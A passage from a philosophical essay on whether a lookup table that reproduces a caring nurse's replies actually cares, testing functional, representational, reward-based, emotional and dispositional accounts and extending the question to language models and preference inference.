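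The table behaves the same way. It stores the suggestion about the neighbor under the history in which the sister doesn't answer, and it has an entry for every other obstacle anyone could raise, so nobody can tell the table from Nora by raising obstacles in conversation. The difference appears only when someone changes what is inside Nora or the table. If an injury destroyed Nora's concern for the man, she would stop suggesting the sister, the neighbor and everything else at once. If she came to believe that the sister was cruel, every plan involving the sister would change, but Nora would still be concerned for the man. No single change to the table has either effect. For example, deleting the entry about the sister leaves the one about the neighbor as it was.

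Suppose an agent can have any one of 10 aims and any one of 100 beliefs about its situation. A system that stores aims and beliefs separately needs 110 items and a procedure for working out what to do from one of each. A lookup table needs 1,000 entries, one for each pair. Replacing one aim in the first system changes what it would do under all 100 beliefs. The same change to the table takes 100 edits, and an editor who stopped halfway would leave a machine that was kind under 50 beliefs and not under the rest. On the functional account, a desire is the single thing that explains the 100 different actions. The table contains the actions but nothing that explains them in this way, so it has no desire for the man's welfare.

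### The best case for the table

A defender of the table can reply that this description leaves out part of the machine. The tree version of Block's machine is always at some position in the tree. The man's first message moves it to a position, which determines the reply. His next message moves it to one new position if he types "I don't know. Maybe." and to another if he says that he photographs bridges. The position is therefore an inner state. Inputs cause it, and it causes behavior and, together with the next input, another inner state. Functionalists define mental states by these kinds of relations.

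The defender can also group together every position at which Nora would be worried about the man, and call being at any of them "worry". The message about bridges puts the table into worry, worry leads it to ask whether he is safe, and the news that he is a photographer takes it out again. On this description, the table has a state that seems to do everything Nora's worry does. A weak functionalism, which requires only some inner state that lies between the right inputs and the right outputs, would have to accept it as worry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that functionalist theories commonly require a desire to play *enough* of a set of typical roles, and that the standard for "enough" is often vague, so a functionalist can set it low.

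Most would refuse, mainly because the defender's method works on any system that behaves exactly as Nora does, whatever is inside it. Anyone can sort such a system's possible histories by what Nora would be feeling and name the groups after her feelings. If that were enough for worry, then anything that behaved like Nora in every situation would worry as she does, and functionalism would lead to the same verdicts as behaviorism.

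In a footnote about a different imaginary robot, Block states a stricter requirement. He claims that some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent and others are not, and that what justifies denying intelligence to the others is that the causal relations among their states do not mirror those among ours. Nora has many states at once. She believes the man may be in danger, remembers a patient who died, and wants to finish her shift. The memory sharpens her worry, and the worry makes her forget the time. The table has one state at a time, its position, and has no parts that could affect each other in this way. The machine also never returns to a position it has left, so nothing in it lasts from one message to the next the way Nora's worry lasts all evening. The programmers could list the positions that they group together as "worry", but being on that list does not affect what a position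 does.

Other labels would also fit. Nora might have a colleague who feels no worry for anybody but has an absolute sense of duty to act as a worried friend would. If the two always act alike, the table's positions could be named after either woman's states, and the replies would be the same. There is a fact about which states produced each woman's words, but nothing in the table makes one set of names correct.

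Block allowed that Martians could be intelligent, and functionalists could likewise accept that a Martian cares about its neighbors. Something in the Martian would have to play the same role in its many kind acts as Nora's concern plays in hers.

### Carrying information about the man

Representational accounts support the table to some extent, even though they start from what goes on inside a system. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein examine whether language models have beliefs and desires. They hold that a system with beliefs and desires must have internal representations, which are states that stand for things in the world, and robust dispositions to act. These two conditions can also be applied to the caring table.

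The table easily has the dispositions. Goldstein and Levinstein worry that a language model's behavior may be too unstable to count as pursuing goals, since a small change in wording can produce a very different answer. The table's behavior is as stable as Nora's. If the man rewords his message, the table does what she would do on reading the new wording.

Whether it has representations depends on what a representation is, and Goldstein and Levinstein survey five conditions that philosophers have proposed:

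- The state must carry information, as smoke carries information about fire. On looser versions of this condition, it is enough to make something more probable. The table's position after the man types "Maybe" does make it more probable that he is in danger.
- The state must help to cause what the system does. The table's position determines its reply, so it meets this condition too.
- The system must reason with its states in ways familiar from everyday psychology. The table never gets from "he may hurt himself" and "his sister could sit with him" to "suggest his sister".
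- The structure of the representation must mirror the structure of what it represents. The tree mirrors the structure of possible conversations. It has no parts that are related to one another as the man, his sister and the bridge are.
- The state must have come about through a selective process, something like evolution. The programmers did choose every entry, but it is debatable whether deliberate choice by designers is selection of the right kind, and a table assembled by accident would fail.

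On the least demanding theory of representation, the table represents the man's danger. Goldstein and Levinstein reach a similar conclusion about memorized answers. If representation requires only carrying information, a system can memorize its answers and still represent, but if it requires reasoning or a robust model of the world, memorization may rule it out.

Even on the generous verdict, the table has no concern for the man. A smoke alarm carries information about fire that causes it to sound, but it does not want anyone to escape. Representations count as beliefs and desires only if they play the right causal role in the system, and Goldstein and Levinstein add that beliefs generally can't be separated from desires. A representational account of caring would require a state that represents the man's doing well and, together with the table's other states, steers it toward bringing that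 about. The functional account already required a state with this role, and the table does not have one.

### Reward and learning

Other philosophers explain desire in terms of learning. *In Praise of Desire* (Arpaly and Schroeder, 2013) argues that to desire something intrinsically is to treat it as a reward, meaning something that sets off a certain kind of learning. A person can get a reward in this technical sense without making any effort. A desire commonly causes feelings and urges to act, but it is distinct from both.

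Pober explains that a reward system keeps estimating how much reward is coming, and the difference between the estimate and the amount that arrives is a learning signal. If a system estimated 2 units and got 5, the signal would be +3, and the system would raise the value it gave to whatever produced the surprise. If it got nothing, the signal would be −2 and the value would fall. In Arpaly and Schroeder's example, Juan, a beginner at dancing, steps back to match his partner's approach, and his partner smiles. If Juan's brain responds with a positive learning signal, he wanted the smile, or perhaps the approval it stood for.

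People also have desires when they aren't learning. Nora, for example, cares about her patients while she sleeps. Pober reports Schroeder's answer that a lasting desire is a way the reward system is organized, like the wiring between a switch and a bulb. Even when Nora isn't thinking about her patients, it is true that if her brain came to represent one as recovering, a learning signal would follow.

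The caring table has nothing like this. Its entries stay the same whether the man thanks it or logs off in despair. It expects no outcome, so nothing that happens can be better or worse than expected. The table can look as if it learns, because Nora learns. If a phrase upset a patient at nine o'clock, the entry for ten o'clock has a gentler one. But that entry was stored before the patient arrived, and would have been there even if nobody had ever used the machine. Pober argues for basing desire on the reward a system expects rather than the reward it receives, which matters for how to judge addicts. The table neither receives nor expects reward, so it would not have desires under his revision either.

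The reward theory's verdict is clear, but the theory is disputable. It implies that a creature could want sunny days without enjoying them, missing them or being moved to do anything about them, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes can be hard to accept. Suppose we attached a learning device to the caring table, so that signs of the man's recovery acted as rewards and adjusted the device's predictions, but the device had no connection to the replies. On the reward theory, the combined machine might now want the man to recover, but its kindness to him would still come entirely from the table. So even if a machine desires someone's welfare, we need to know whether that desire produces its kindness before we can say that it is kind because it cares.

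The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *In Praise of Desire* accepts that desires may need the reward system to turn them into action, but doubts that all desires are located there, since some might come from judgments about what would be best, regardless of how rewarding it is. The table makes no such judgments, so it would not have desires on that view either.

### Feeling for someone

Many philosophers who write about caring, not just desire, think it essentially involves emotion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Agnieszka Jaworska holds that to care about someone is to be motivated to act for that person's welfare for its own sake, to tend to notice what affects it, and to have the emotions that go with this, such as fear when the person is in danger and relief when things work out. Helm and David Shoemaker also explain caring through emotional dispositions.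 Shoemaker's *Caring, Identification, and Agency* (2003) connects caring to self-determination, since what people are moved to do on reflection ultimately depends on what they care about most.

The table produces the signs of fear and relief at the right moments, but it has no fear for good news to relieve. Much of Nora's caring also happens when she isn't responding to anyone, such as when she lies awake wondering whether he reached his sister. Between messages, the typing version of the table does nothing. A version that controlled a robot would toss and turn in bed at the right hours without wondering about anyone.

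Block thinks it is far from obvious that even a robot that calculates its responses from a theory of someone's psychology has emotions just because it handles descriptions of them. The lookup table is further from having emotions, because its programmers did all the work with descriptions before they switched it on.

The verdict is less certain here than on the reward theory, because nobody has a settled account of what produces feeling. If feelings are functional states, the table lacks them because its states don't interact in the right way. If they depend on something else, such as biology or some unknown property of matter, a description of the table's processing cannot prove that it feels nothing. But a feeling would count as caring only if it rose and fell with the man's fortunes and helped explain what the table did for him, and the lookup procedure already fully explains what the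 table did.

The emotional account is also stricter than the functional one about people. A man who has nursed his wife for two years may no longer feel anything but tiredness, yet still get up at three every night to turn her and look for another pillow when the usual one hurts her. On the functional account, he cares because he wants her to be comfortable. On the emotional account, he still cares only if exhaustion is hiding his disposition to feel for her and has not destroyed it. The two accounts can give different answers about him and the same answer about the table, because the table neither feels anything for the man nor wants anything for him.

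Some accounts set a still higher standard. They hold that caring requires endorsing one's own desires, as in Harry Frankfurt's work on desires about desires. The table doesn't meet this standard because it has no desires to endorse.

### Caring as a set of dispositions

Dispositional accounts are the most favorable to the claim that the table cares. Block quotes Ryle's remark that when we judge whether a performance is intelligent, we inquire "into capacities, skills, habits, liabilities and bents", not into causes. Applied to caring, this is plain behaviorism, and if Ryle kept strictly to behavior, he would have to say that the table cares.

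A less strict dispositional account counts dispositions to feel and think as well as dispositions to act. Eric Schwitzgebel has defended such an account of belief. Someone who believes that the ice is thin is disposed to walk around it, but also to feel nervous on it and to draw conclusions about skating. On a similar view of caring, Nora's caring about the man includes dispositions to be glad when he is safe and to keep thinking about him. The table has only her outward dispositions, so it matches at most part of the pattern. This account is not behaviorist, and the caring table is no objection to it.

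The two kinds of dispositional account also differ over the machine that stores aims and uses its own intelligence to pursue them. On nearly every account, this machine is a better candidate for caring than the table. On the functional account, it wants the man to have company tonight, since it would think of the neighbor for itself if his sister didn't answer. But it doesn't want this out of a wish for him to be well. If his sister turned out to be the person he was trying to get away from, Nora would give up the plan out of concern for him, whereas the machine would give it up because the table lists a different aim for the new history. The machine wants a series of things for him, and the connection between them is still in the table. If the programmers replaced all the entries with the single aim that he should fare well, and the machine worked out the rest, a functionalist would have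 little reason left to deny that it cared about him.

| Account | What caring requires | What the caring table has | Does the table care? | Does the machine with stored aims care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | A desire for someone's welfare that combines with beliefs and finds new means | A position in the tree, and one response for each | No, except on a very weak version | Partly: it wants each thing, one at a time |
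| Representational | States that represent the person and guide action toward their welfare | A position that carries some information about the person | No, though it may represent | Probably, at least while it pursues an aim |
| Reward-based | The person's welfare acts as a reward and drives learning | Entries that never change | No | Only if the person's welfare drives its learning |
| Emotional | Fear, relief and other feelings that follow the person's fortunes | Words that express them | Almost certainly not | Only if it also feels |
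| Dispositional, behavior only | Doing what a caring agent would do | All of it | Yes | Yes |
| Dispositional, with feeling and thought | Acting, feeling and thinking as a caring agent would | The actions only | No | Only if it also feels |

The accounts on which the table doesn't care are not entirely independent, because several of them require something inside the system that connects many different acts of kindness to one person's good. A behaviorist could reject this shared assumption, but would then have to either accept that Radioman and the woman who stutters want what they are disposed to do, or explain why they don't without mentioning what goes on inside them.

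### Drilled kindness in people

People also have stored responses, and a theory of caring is a bad one if it implies that they never care when they use them. A nurse who tells families about a death may have practiced one sentence until she can say it under any strain, and still care about the families. But most people say "How are you?" to a cashier without wondering how the cashier is.

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle separates habits, which people acquire by drill, from intelligent capacities, which they acquire by training. A recruit learns to slope arms by repeating the same motions until he could do it half asleep. He learns to read a map by having someone criticize his attempts and by coming to use his own judgment. Each performance of a habit copies the ones before it, but a trained person learns from each performance and improves. Ryle thought that training usually includes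 plenty of drill. The nurse's sentence comes from drill, and her skill in seeing when a family wants her to sit down or stop talking comes from training.

The distinction shows in people's behavior because human habits are narrow. If the cashier answers that her father died this morning, a customer who only has good manners may say "Have a nice day" anyway, but one who cares will put the shopping down. So a wide range of fitting responses is good evidence that a person isn't acting by rote.

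The caring table responds by rote without being narrow. The programmers prepared all its responses in advance, and it only copies them, as in drill. But it has an entry for the father's death and for every later turn of the conversation, so its responses fit new circumstances as well as a trained person's. They even improve with experience whenever Nora's would. By Ryle's outward signs, the table counts as trained. To call it drilled, he would have to look at how it produces its responses, which is the inquiry into causes that he wanted to avoid.

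The nurse's sentence differs from an entry in the table, even if the words are identical. She may have learned it because she wanted families to hear something clear and gentle on days when she was too tired to find words. If it frightened people, she would notice and change it. If she forgot it, she would say something else. She can be using the sentence out of concern for the families even while she is thinking about lunch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a desire that is not currently active in someone's mind a standing desire. Some philosophers deny that standing desires are real desires and say they are only dispositions to form them. But a standing wish to comfort the family explains why the nurse, while reciting the sentence without thinking, notices a small change in a daughter's face.

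Another nurse on the ward might have learned the same sentence from a manual and not care whether it helps. She resembles the table when she says it, but she has beliefs and wants of her own, and she may care a great deal about her son. To find out which nurse cares, someone could ask the hospital to ban the sentence and watch what each nurse did the next day. The test wouldn't work on a complete caring table, because the table would already contain Nora's response to the ban.

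### Credit for a kind act

A related debate is about moral worth, or when a right act earns moral credit for the person who did it. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that people deserve praise when they act out of intrinsic desires for the right or the good. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains their view through Huckleberry Finn, who protects Jim from slave-catchers although he thinks Jim is somebody's property. On Arpaly and Schroeder's reading, Huck deserves praise because he acts on a desire that everybody be treated with respect, even though he also wants property rights upheld. The review adds that Huck would get no credit if he had merely wanted never to hand over a friend, because the same desire would have led him to shield a friend who was about to do something dreadful.

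Julia Markovits, in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010), argues that a right act has moral worth when the agent's reasons for doing it are the reasons that make it right. It is right to ask the man whether he is thinking of hurting himself because he may be. Carl might ask his patient the same question because she can't change her will in his favor if she is dead. That reason doesn't make the act right, so his asking would have no moral worth.

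The table has no reason of its own, good or bad. For a consideration to be someone's reason, that person must in some way take it in and be moved by it. The table's reply depends on the desperate man's words, and his danger affects the reply only because the programmers matched those words to what Nora would do. A defender could object that the table does respond to reasons, since its reply to the desperate man includes a question about self-harm and its reply to the surveyor does not. But a thermostat turns on the heating when the family is cold, and nobody thinks it does this because cold is unpleasant for them.

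In people, credit and caring don't always go together. Nora's dutiful colleague feels nothing for the man, yet she may deserve full credit for helping him if she acts from a desire to treat him as he deserves. If Nora held a patient's hand one afternoon only because her supervisor was watching, she would earn no credit for it, but she would still care about the patient. So the table's failure to earn credit doesn't by itself prove that it doesn't care. Someone would have to show that it never has a reason for what it does. That follows from its having no desires or beliefs, which most of the accounts of caring already implied.

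Drilled kindness is harder to assess on Arpaly and Schroeder's view. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they partly excuse addicts on the ground that habit drives addictive behavior more than desire does. By the same reasoning, the nurse's practiced sentence should earn her less credit than words she chose on the spot. The reviewer doubts that habit is an excuse and asks whether cruelty is more excusable when it is habitual. If it isn't, there is no obvious reason to discount habitual kindness either, at least in someone who took up the habit out of concern and would drop it if it did harm.

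Arpaly and Schroeder count moral indifference as enough to make someone blameworthy, even without ill will. The table is not moved by the man's welfare, but it is no more blameworthy for this than a stone is. Indifference is a fault in someone who acts on desires and beliefs that leave no room for other people, and the table does not act on desires or beliefs. If a misprint made it answer the man coldly, he would have a complaint against whoever made the misprint or was supposed to check the entry.

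## Whether the caring belongs to the people who wrote the table

When a stored reply comforts someone, it is natural to credit whoever stored it. Block writes of his machine that "all the intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers." If it answers with a clever pun, the programmers might say that their colleague Jones thought of it and that Jones is very clever. The parallel claim is that the caring table passes on the caring of the people who wrote it. If so, the man who asks about bridges is right to sense concern in the question about hurting himself, but he is mistaken about whose concern it is.

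### The two-way radio

Block compares his machine with a two-way radio. If Nora talked to the man over one, the radio would emit kind replies, but nobody would think the radio was kind. Block regards both devices as conduits for intelligence, but he says the machine has its own capacity to reply, while the radio depends on a person at the other end who hears the question and thinks of an answer. The machine's programmers receive nothing the interrogator types, and they influence its replies only through what they stored beforehand.

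Block keeps to this distinction even if the programmers work during the test, extending the strings and reusing the tape that the conversation has already passed. The machine is still the one responding, because the programmers never see what the interrogator types. He contrasts this with an infamous "machine" of long ago in which a hidden person listened to the questions and answered them.

Whether a reply was written in advance hardly matters for a pun, which is just as clever if Jones thought of it ten years ago, but it matters a great deal for caring. Over the radio, Nora is worried about this man, and she becomes more worried if he stops answering. The people who wrote the table do not know that he exists. At most they cared about whoever might one day type such a message, as the person who hangs a lifebelt on a pier cares about strangers who may fall in. That is real concern, and if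 he gets through the night he may have reason to be grateful for it. But it does not increase at midnight when his replies get shorter, so however kind the writers were, the table conveys less concern than the radio does.

### Three origins for one table

Suppose there are three copies of the caring table with identical entries. Volunteers who had each lost a friend to suicide compiled the first over many years, using the theory of Nora, because they wanted strangers to get the best help they could imagine. Contractors who were paid by the entry compiled the second from the same theory and never thought about anyone who might use it. The third formed by chance when stray particles magnetized a blank tape in exactly the right pattern.

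The man gets the same replies from all three copies of the table. If the caring in a reply belongs to the people who wrote the table, he receives the volunteers' concern from the first copy and nobody's from the accidental one. The contractors' copy is harder to describe because the contractors had no concern to pass on. Perhaps the caring is Nora's, since the entries record what she would do. But she may have known nothing about the project, or objected to it. Her kindness explains the wording of the replies, but she didn't write them.

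Block's claim that the machine's intelligence belongs to its programmers doesn't automatically carry over to caring. A team can't write a table full of clever replies unless somebody involved is clever, but it can write a table full of kind replies if its members merely know what a kind person would say. Carl, the nurse who hopes for an inheritance, knows that. A kind entry shows that its author understood kindness, which doesn't necessarily mean the author cared.

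If Block is right that a machine assembled by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent as one with authors, it matters very little whether the caring belongs to the people who wrote the table. The three caring tables process information identically, so if the accidental one cares about nobody because of how it works, the other two care about nobody for the same reason. Neither the volunteers' love nor the contractors' indifference determines whether their table cares.

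Attributing the caring to the people who wrote the table explains why the table seems to care, but it isn't evidence that the table doesn't. People who care could also build a machine that cares, so someone who accepts this explanation still has to look inside the table.

### Tracing an improbable table to its source

In *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, argues that philosophers should not take the table's existence for granted. GLUT stands for "giant lookup table". GAZP stands for "generalized anti-zombie principle", his principle against the idea of zombies, beings that behave exactly like people but have no consciousness. A table that reproduced a human brain's responses would produce descriptions of its inner life and philosophy papers about consciousness. Yudkowsky asks how anyone came to have such a table.

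The question matters because there are so many possible tables. A table only a hundred bits long is one of 2^100 possibilities, about 10^30, and a table of human responses would be far longer. Anyone who produces exactly the right one must have had some way of finding it. Yudkowsky calls the search for where the right table came from Follow-The-Improbability.

Yudkowsky asks where the table came from and considers several possible answers. If somebody computed it from a description of a human brain, its papers about consciousness come from a conscious process, and the table is like a cellphone, which can talk about consciousness because of the person on the other end of the line. If somebody instead generated a vast bin of random tables and picked out the one that matched a person, the source is whatever did the picking. A philosopher may insist that the right table came out of the bin by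 pure chance. Yudkowsky answers that the source is then the philosopher's own specification, since it singled out this table from all the others. He judges the table itself only in the case where someone really did draw it by chance, with nobody choosing. In his opinion, that table wouldn't be conscious, because there has to be more to consciousness than inputs and outputs.

This last conclusion agrees with Block's about the accidental machine. The cellphone is a looser comparison than Block's radio, because a person on the phone hears what the caller says. But Yudkowsky is asking what explains the words, and for that it doesn't matter whether their source is listening or died long ago.

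Yudkowsky's argument also suggests a possible source of the caring that Block's account leaves out. He remarks that computing the table from a brain's specification would create countless human beings along the way, many of them in pain. If the contractors worked out Nora's responses by simulating her in enough detail, a simulated Nora might have read the man's exact message and worried about him. If the volunteers used a shortcut, the contractors' copy would then have more caring in its history than theirs. This depends on whether a simulated worry is a real worry, a question on which Block himself came to have doubts.

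If we trace kind words back, we will usually reach someone who was kind, or at least someone who had learned from kind people what kindness sounds like. But a source need not share the property it explains. Nora's own kindness is improbable too, and its explanation includes her parents and, further back, natural selection, which has no concern for anybody. We still regard her caring as real, and as hers rather than her parents'. We can stop tracing at Nora because her own concern affects how she answers the man. We can use Yudkowsky's method to find where the improbability came from, but we need something else to settle whether the thing that was produced now cares.

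Yudkowsky ends by applying the method to people who expect an arbitrarily designed AI to turn out moral. He will accept that an AI does improbably nice things if they can tell him how they chose its design from the huge space of possible designs.

### Libraries, photocopies and language models

The claim about authors now has a well-known modern form, which concerns language models, programs trained to predict the next word across an enormous body of human writing. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that it is a mistake to think of these models as agents. They compare them to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use what other people know. In their view, humans create new beliefs and values, and these technologies transmit and organize them. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter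 is in effect dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants and millions of other letter writers, as well as the workers who rated the model's answers. Farrell and colleagues think people see an agent there for the same reason storytellers invented Peter Rabbit, which is that large bodies of information are easier to grasp as characters.

*AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) goes further, arguing that a language model creates a social relationship between its user and the people who wrote its training text, though the machinery gives the user the illusion of dealing only with the machine. The paper adds that someone with access to the model and the text can trace an output back to individual sources. On this view, the man who asks a chatbot about bridges is in contact with the people in the training text who wrote gently to strangers in trouble. But his message doesn't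 reach them, so the contact is like the lookup table's, not the radio's. The training text also includes the writing of bullies and swindlers, and the view doesn't by itself explain why the man hears from the gentle people.

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) carefully try to work out how a machine could pass on what people mean. They call the view that models are only cultural technologies "bibliotechnism". Defenders of this view have to explain how models can write meaningful sentences that nobody has written before. A photocopy of a biography refers to Shakespeare because a causal chain connects it to the biographer's words, and it would do so even if the page had blown into a broken copier. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative meaning. They then imagine a program that replaces each name in a sentence with another, and turns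 a true sentence about Shakespeare into "Barack Obama was born in 1564." Perhaps nobody has ever had that thought, but the false sentence is still meaningful because the program copies people's words and preserves the sentence structure. They argue that language models do something similar on a larger scale, picking up whatever makes human text intelligible and carrying it over into new sentences.

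Copying a message preserves its meaning better than its sympathy. Suppose a man writes to Tom's widow, "I'm so sorry about Tom." A photocopy of the letter still refers to Tom. If another widow finds the copy in a library book, she can understand it, but nobody has expressed sympathy for her. Similarly, a model's "I'm so sorry about the job" may get its meaning from thousands of human condolences, but the people who wrote them were sorry about other people's losses. Bibliotechnism can therefore explain what the model's words mean without supposing that anyone is concerned for the man who lost his job.

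### Names that nobody has used before

Lederman and Mahowald doubt that bibliotechnism is a complete account. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and state true facts about them. The model described "Marion Starlight", who criticized the French monarchy, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had used it for him before, so its reference couldn't have come from the training text. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. They present the example as an illustration and say that establishing how reliably models can do this would take much more work.

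Block's table could produce the same paragraph without raising this problem, because whoever stored "Marion Starlight" would have been thinking of Robespierre while typing it. Somebody thought of every sentence in the table, so the programmers get the credit for its puns. Most of a language model's sentences have no such author, though a model can also reproduce passages it has memorized.

Lederman and Mahowald consider four other sources for the human intentions that bibliotechnism needs. The intentions might come from the people who rate a model's answers during training, but models without that training seem to refer just as well. They might come from the model's makers, as a thermometer's makers intend any reading to stand for a temperature, even one nobody has ever thought about. But two teams could build the same model, one to measure the probabilities of sentences and the other as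 a chatbot, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's words had meaning. This objection resembles the argument from identical tables with different authors. The intentions might belong to the user who writes the prompt, but the same prompt could come up by chance. Lederman and Mahowald find the reader's intentions the most promising source, although a reader can also understand a sentence that the wind has shaped in sand, and that sentence means nothing.

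They suggest that the simplest explanation may be that the model intends the name to stand for Robespierre. For an interpretationist, that would make the intention real. Kindness raises a similar problem. Suppose the man mentions that he is minding a neighbor's parrot, and a model suggests taking it to his sister's tonight, because it would give him a reason to visit and she has always wanted to meet it. Nobody who wrote the training text was concerned with this man, his sister and the parrot. Saying that the model wants him to have company is simpler than listing the passages that contributed to the suggestion.

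However, interpretationism is little help to anyone who thinks the caring table cares about nobody, because it implies that the table cares too. They have to rely on Lederman and Mahowald's more modest point that several other theories, including some forms of functionalism, also count a good explanation in terms of intentions as some evidence that the system has those intentions. What is found inside the system can outweigh this evidence. For the table it would, because the suggestion about the parrot is one more stored entry.

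### Explaining kindness away by its history

Some critics think that facts about a model's training are enough to rule out a mind. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call this the etiological strategy and distinguish two versions. Critics try to show either that a mental state is superfluous, because the training already explains the behavior, or that a system with such a history could not have the mental state at all.

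Explaining a system's behavior by its training makes a mental explanation unnecessary only if the two compete and the one from training is better. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that they often don't compete. Predicting the next word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logical problem, so a model might learn to reason by learning to predict. Even when the explanations compete, the one from training may be too uninformative to be better. "It was trained to predict text" fits whatever a model does, so it doesn't help us predict which tasks the model will fail, whereas the claim that a model understands other people's false beliefs helps us predict how it will handle new cases.

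Neither of these defenses works for the caring table. The explanation "the programmers stored this sentence for this message" predicts the reply word for word, and correctly predicts that the reply would change if they had stored another sentence. It leaves nothing for the table's supposed concern to explain. So the table's history does debunk its kindness, but only because the table works in a way that makes its history such a complete explanation. For a language model, the explanation "people wrote kind things and the model learned from them" is much less specific, and by itself it is compatible with the model having learned to want what those people wanted.

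Grzankowski and colleagues concede more about feelings. A model trained on people's descriptions of their experiences would write sentences like "I was so worried about you" whether or not it had any experiences, so here the explanation from training plausibly does compete with the mental one. A critic can therefore discount what a model writes about its feelings, but this is no argument against its desiring someone's welfare.

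The version that rules out mental states altogether would have to name a history that caring requires. A critic might propose that only a creature that has itself been hurt or looked after can care. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that similar proposals about consciousness rest on disputed theories, which the critic has to defend first. They defend a "modest inflationism", on which it can be legitimate to attribute beliefs and desires to language models in an undemanding sense, as internal states that have content and play the right causal role. They urge more caution about consciousness and moral agency. So on emotional accounts of caring, their defense covers only part of what caring requires.

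### Rewards and upbringing

Block considers the objection that his argument would make every machine's intelligence the property of its designers. He replies that if people ever build an intelligent machine, they will probably do it by giving it mechanisms for learning and solving problems. The intelligence would then be its own, "just as our intelligence is no less ours" even if enormously skillful parents were mostly responsible for it. Makers of language models give them a kind of upbringing. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes how further training teaches a model that can already predict text to play a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The methods include training on selected conversations and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model toward answers that a second model, trained on human judgments, scores highly.

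Reward alone can't make values a system's own. The caring table could have a fourth origin, in which an engineer starts with random entries and lets the public rate the replies. She keeps the ones people like, replaces the others at random and repeats this until the table matches the other three copies. Reward has shaped every entry and no author thought of any of them, but the table is identical to the others, so if they care about nobody, neither does this one. The same praise can also have different results in children. One child learns to say sorry when an adult is listening, while another comes to care that she has hurt her brother. Upbringing gives the second child a value of her own because it has changed what she wants, and she will now find ways of making it up to him that nobody taught her.

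Whether training does anything like that to a language model depends on what it changes inside the model, and recent research suggests that it often modifies what is already there. Marks and colleagues propose, in the persona selection model summarized in *Story Imprinting* (2026), that a model first learns to simulate many people and fictional characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. The experiments in *Story Imprinting* are consistent with this model. The researchers trained models further on third-person stories about human characters, which contained no direct evidence about the assistant, and found that the characters' traits could transfer to it. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple classifiers can detect emotional content in a model's internal activity equally well before and after assistant training. The later training rearranges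 the model's representation of emotion but does not create it. This result concerns information about emotions, which a system could have without feeling any.

If this picture is right, training an assistant differs from raising a child in an important way, because a child doesn't start with a thousand finished characters from which her parents choose one. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) warns that because the assistant's values come from fragments of many speakers, it may value things nobody intended. But Nora also got her patience from an aunt and her bluntness from a ward sister, and both are hers, so where a value came from doesn't settle whose it is now. A model's concern for the man would be its own if it had a lasting desire for his welfare that worked together with its beliefs about him, even if every part of that desire had once belonged to somebody else.

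The comparison with casting an actor raises a more serious doubt. An actor playing Nora can improvise good lines that no author wrote while thinking about the train home. He has wants of his own apart from the role, and he acts on them when the play ends. A language model playing the assistant may have no such wants. In that case the character's aims are the only ones at work, and it makes little sense to call them a pretense. Or the model may easily switch to other characters with other aims, and then its concern for the man lasts only as long as it is playing the assistant.

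## Whether values can be read off a complete record of behavior

The origin of a system's kindness does not settle whether the system cares, and it is often hard to examine what goes on inside a system. Behavior is easier to observe, and the caring table is a complete account of it. Suppose somebody gave a stranger a printout of the whole table as a description of Nora. The stranger would know what she would do in every possible situation, including situations that will never arise. But this may not tell him what she values, because the printout describes the machine just as well as it describes Nora. If it is enough to prove that Nora cares about the man who asks about bridges, it also proves that the machine does.

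In computer science, a policy is a function that assigns an action to every possible history. Nora and the table have the same policy, so the stranger needs to know whether anything with that policy must have the same values.

### One policy, many rewards

Researchers who want machines to help people sometimes try to infer what people want from what they do, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. This would be fairly easy if people always did what best served their wants, but they forget things, misjudge odds and give in to habit. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function assigns each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants to do it. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, which specifies what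 the person does in each situation, and it contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function fit a policy if together they produce exactly that policy.

Consider a tiny piece of Nora's policy. She gets a message from either the man who has lost his job or the surveyor, and she can either ask whether the sender is safe or send a list of bridges. She asks the man and sends the surveyor the list. Here are three ways to explain this:

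| Explanation | Man: ask | Man: list | Surveyor: ask | Surveyor: list | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | 5 | −10 | −1 | 2 | Choose the action with the highest reward |
| Reversed | −5 | 10 | 1 | −2 | Choose the action with the lowest reward |
| Routine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ask the man and send the surveyor the list, whatever the rewards are |

The kind explanation is the one people would give of Nora. The reversed explanation describes someone who wants the man harmed and always picks the least effective way to harm him. The routine explanation describes something that wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. All three account for both replies, and anyone can extend them to Nora's whole policy.

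Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function fits every policy, given a suitable planner. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the policy anyway. Nora's behavior is therefore compatible with a passion for selling postcards of bridges, if her planner ignores that passion.

Some ambiguities about reward are harmless, such as whether every number in the kind row is doubled. An observer can often resolve others by watching more: if two reward functions favor the same action in one situation, watching a rational person in a different situation can often distinguish them. More watching doesn't help with Nora, because her record already covers every situation. The three explanations differ in what would happen if someone changed the rewards. If someone replaced the kind rewards with the reversed ones and kept the "choose the highest" planner, the man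 would get the list. With the routine planner, the same swap would make no difference. The record contains Nora's responses to everything that could happen to her, but it doesn't identify which part of her is the reward, so nobody can use it to look up the result of changing that part.

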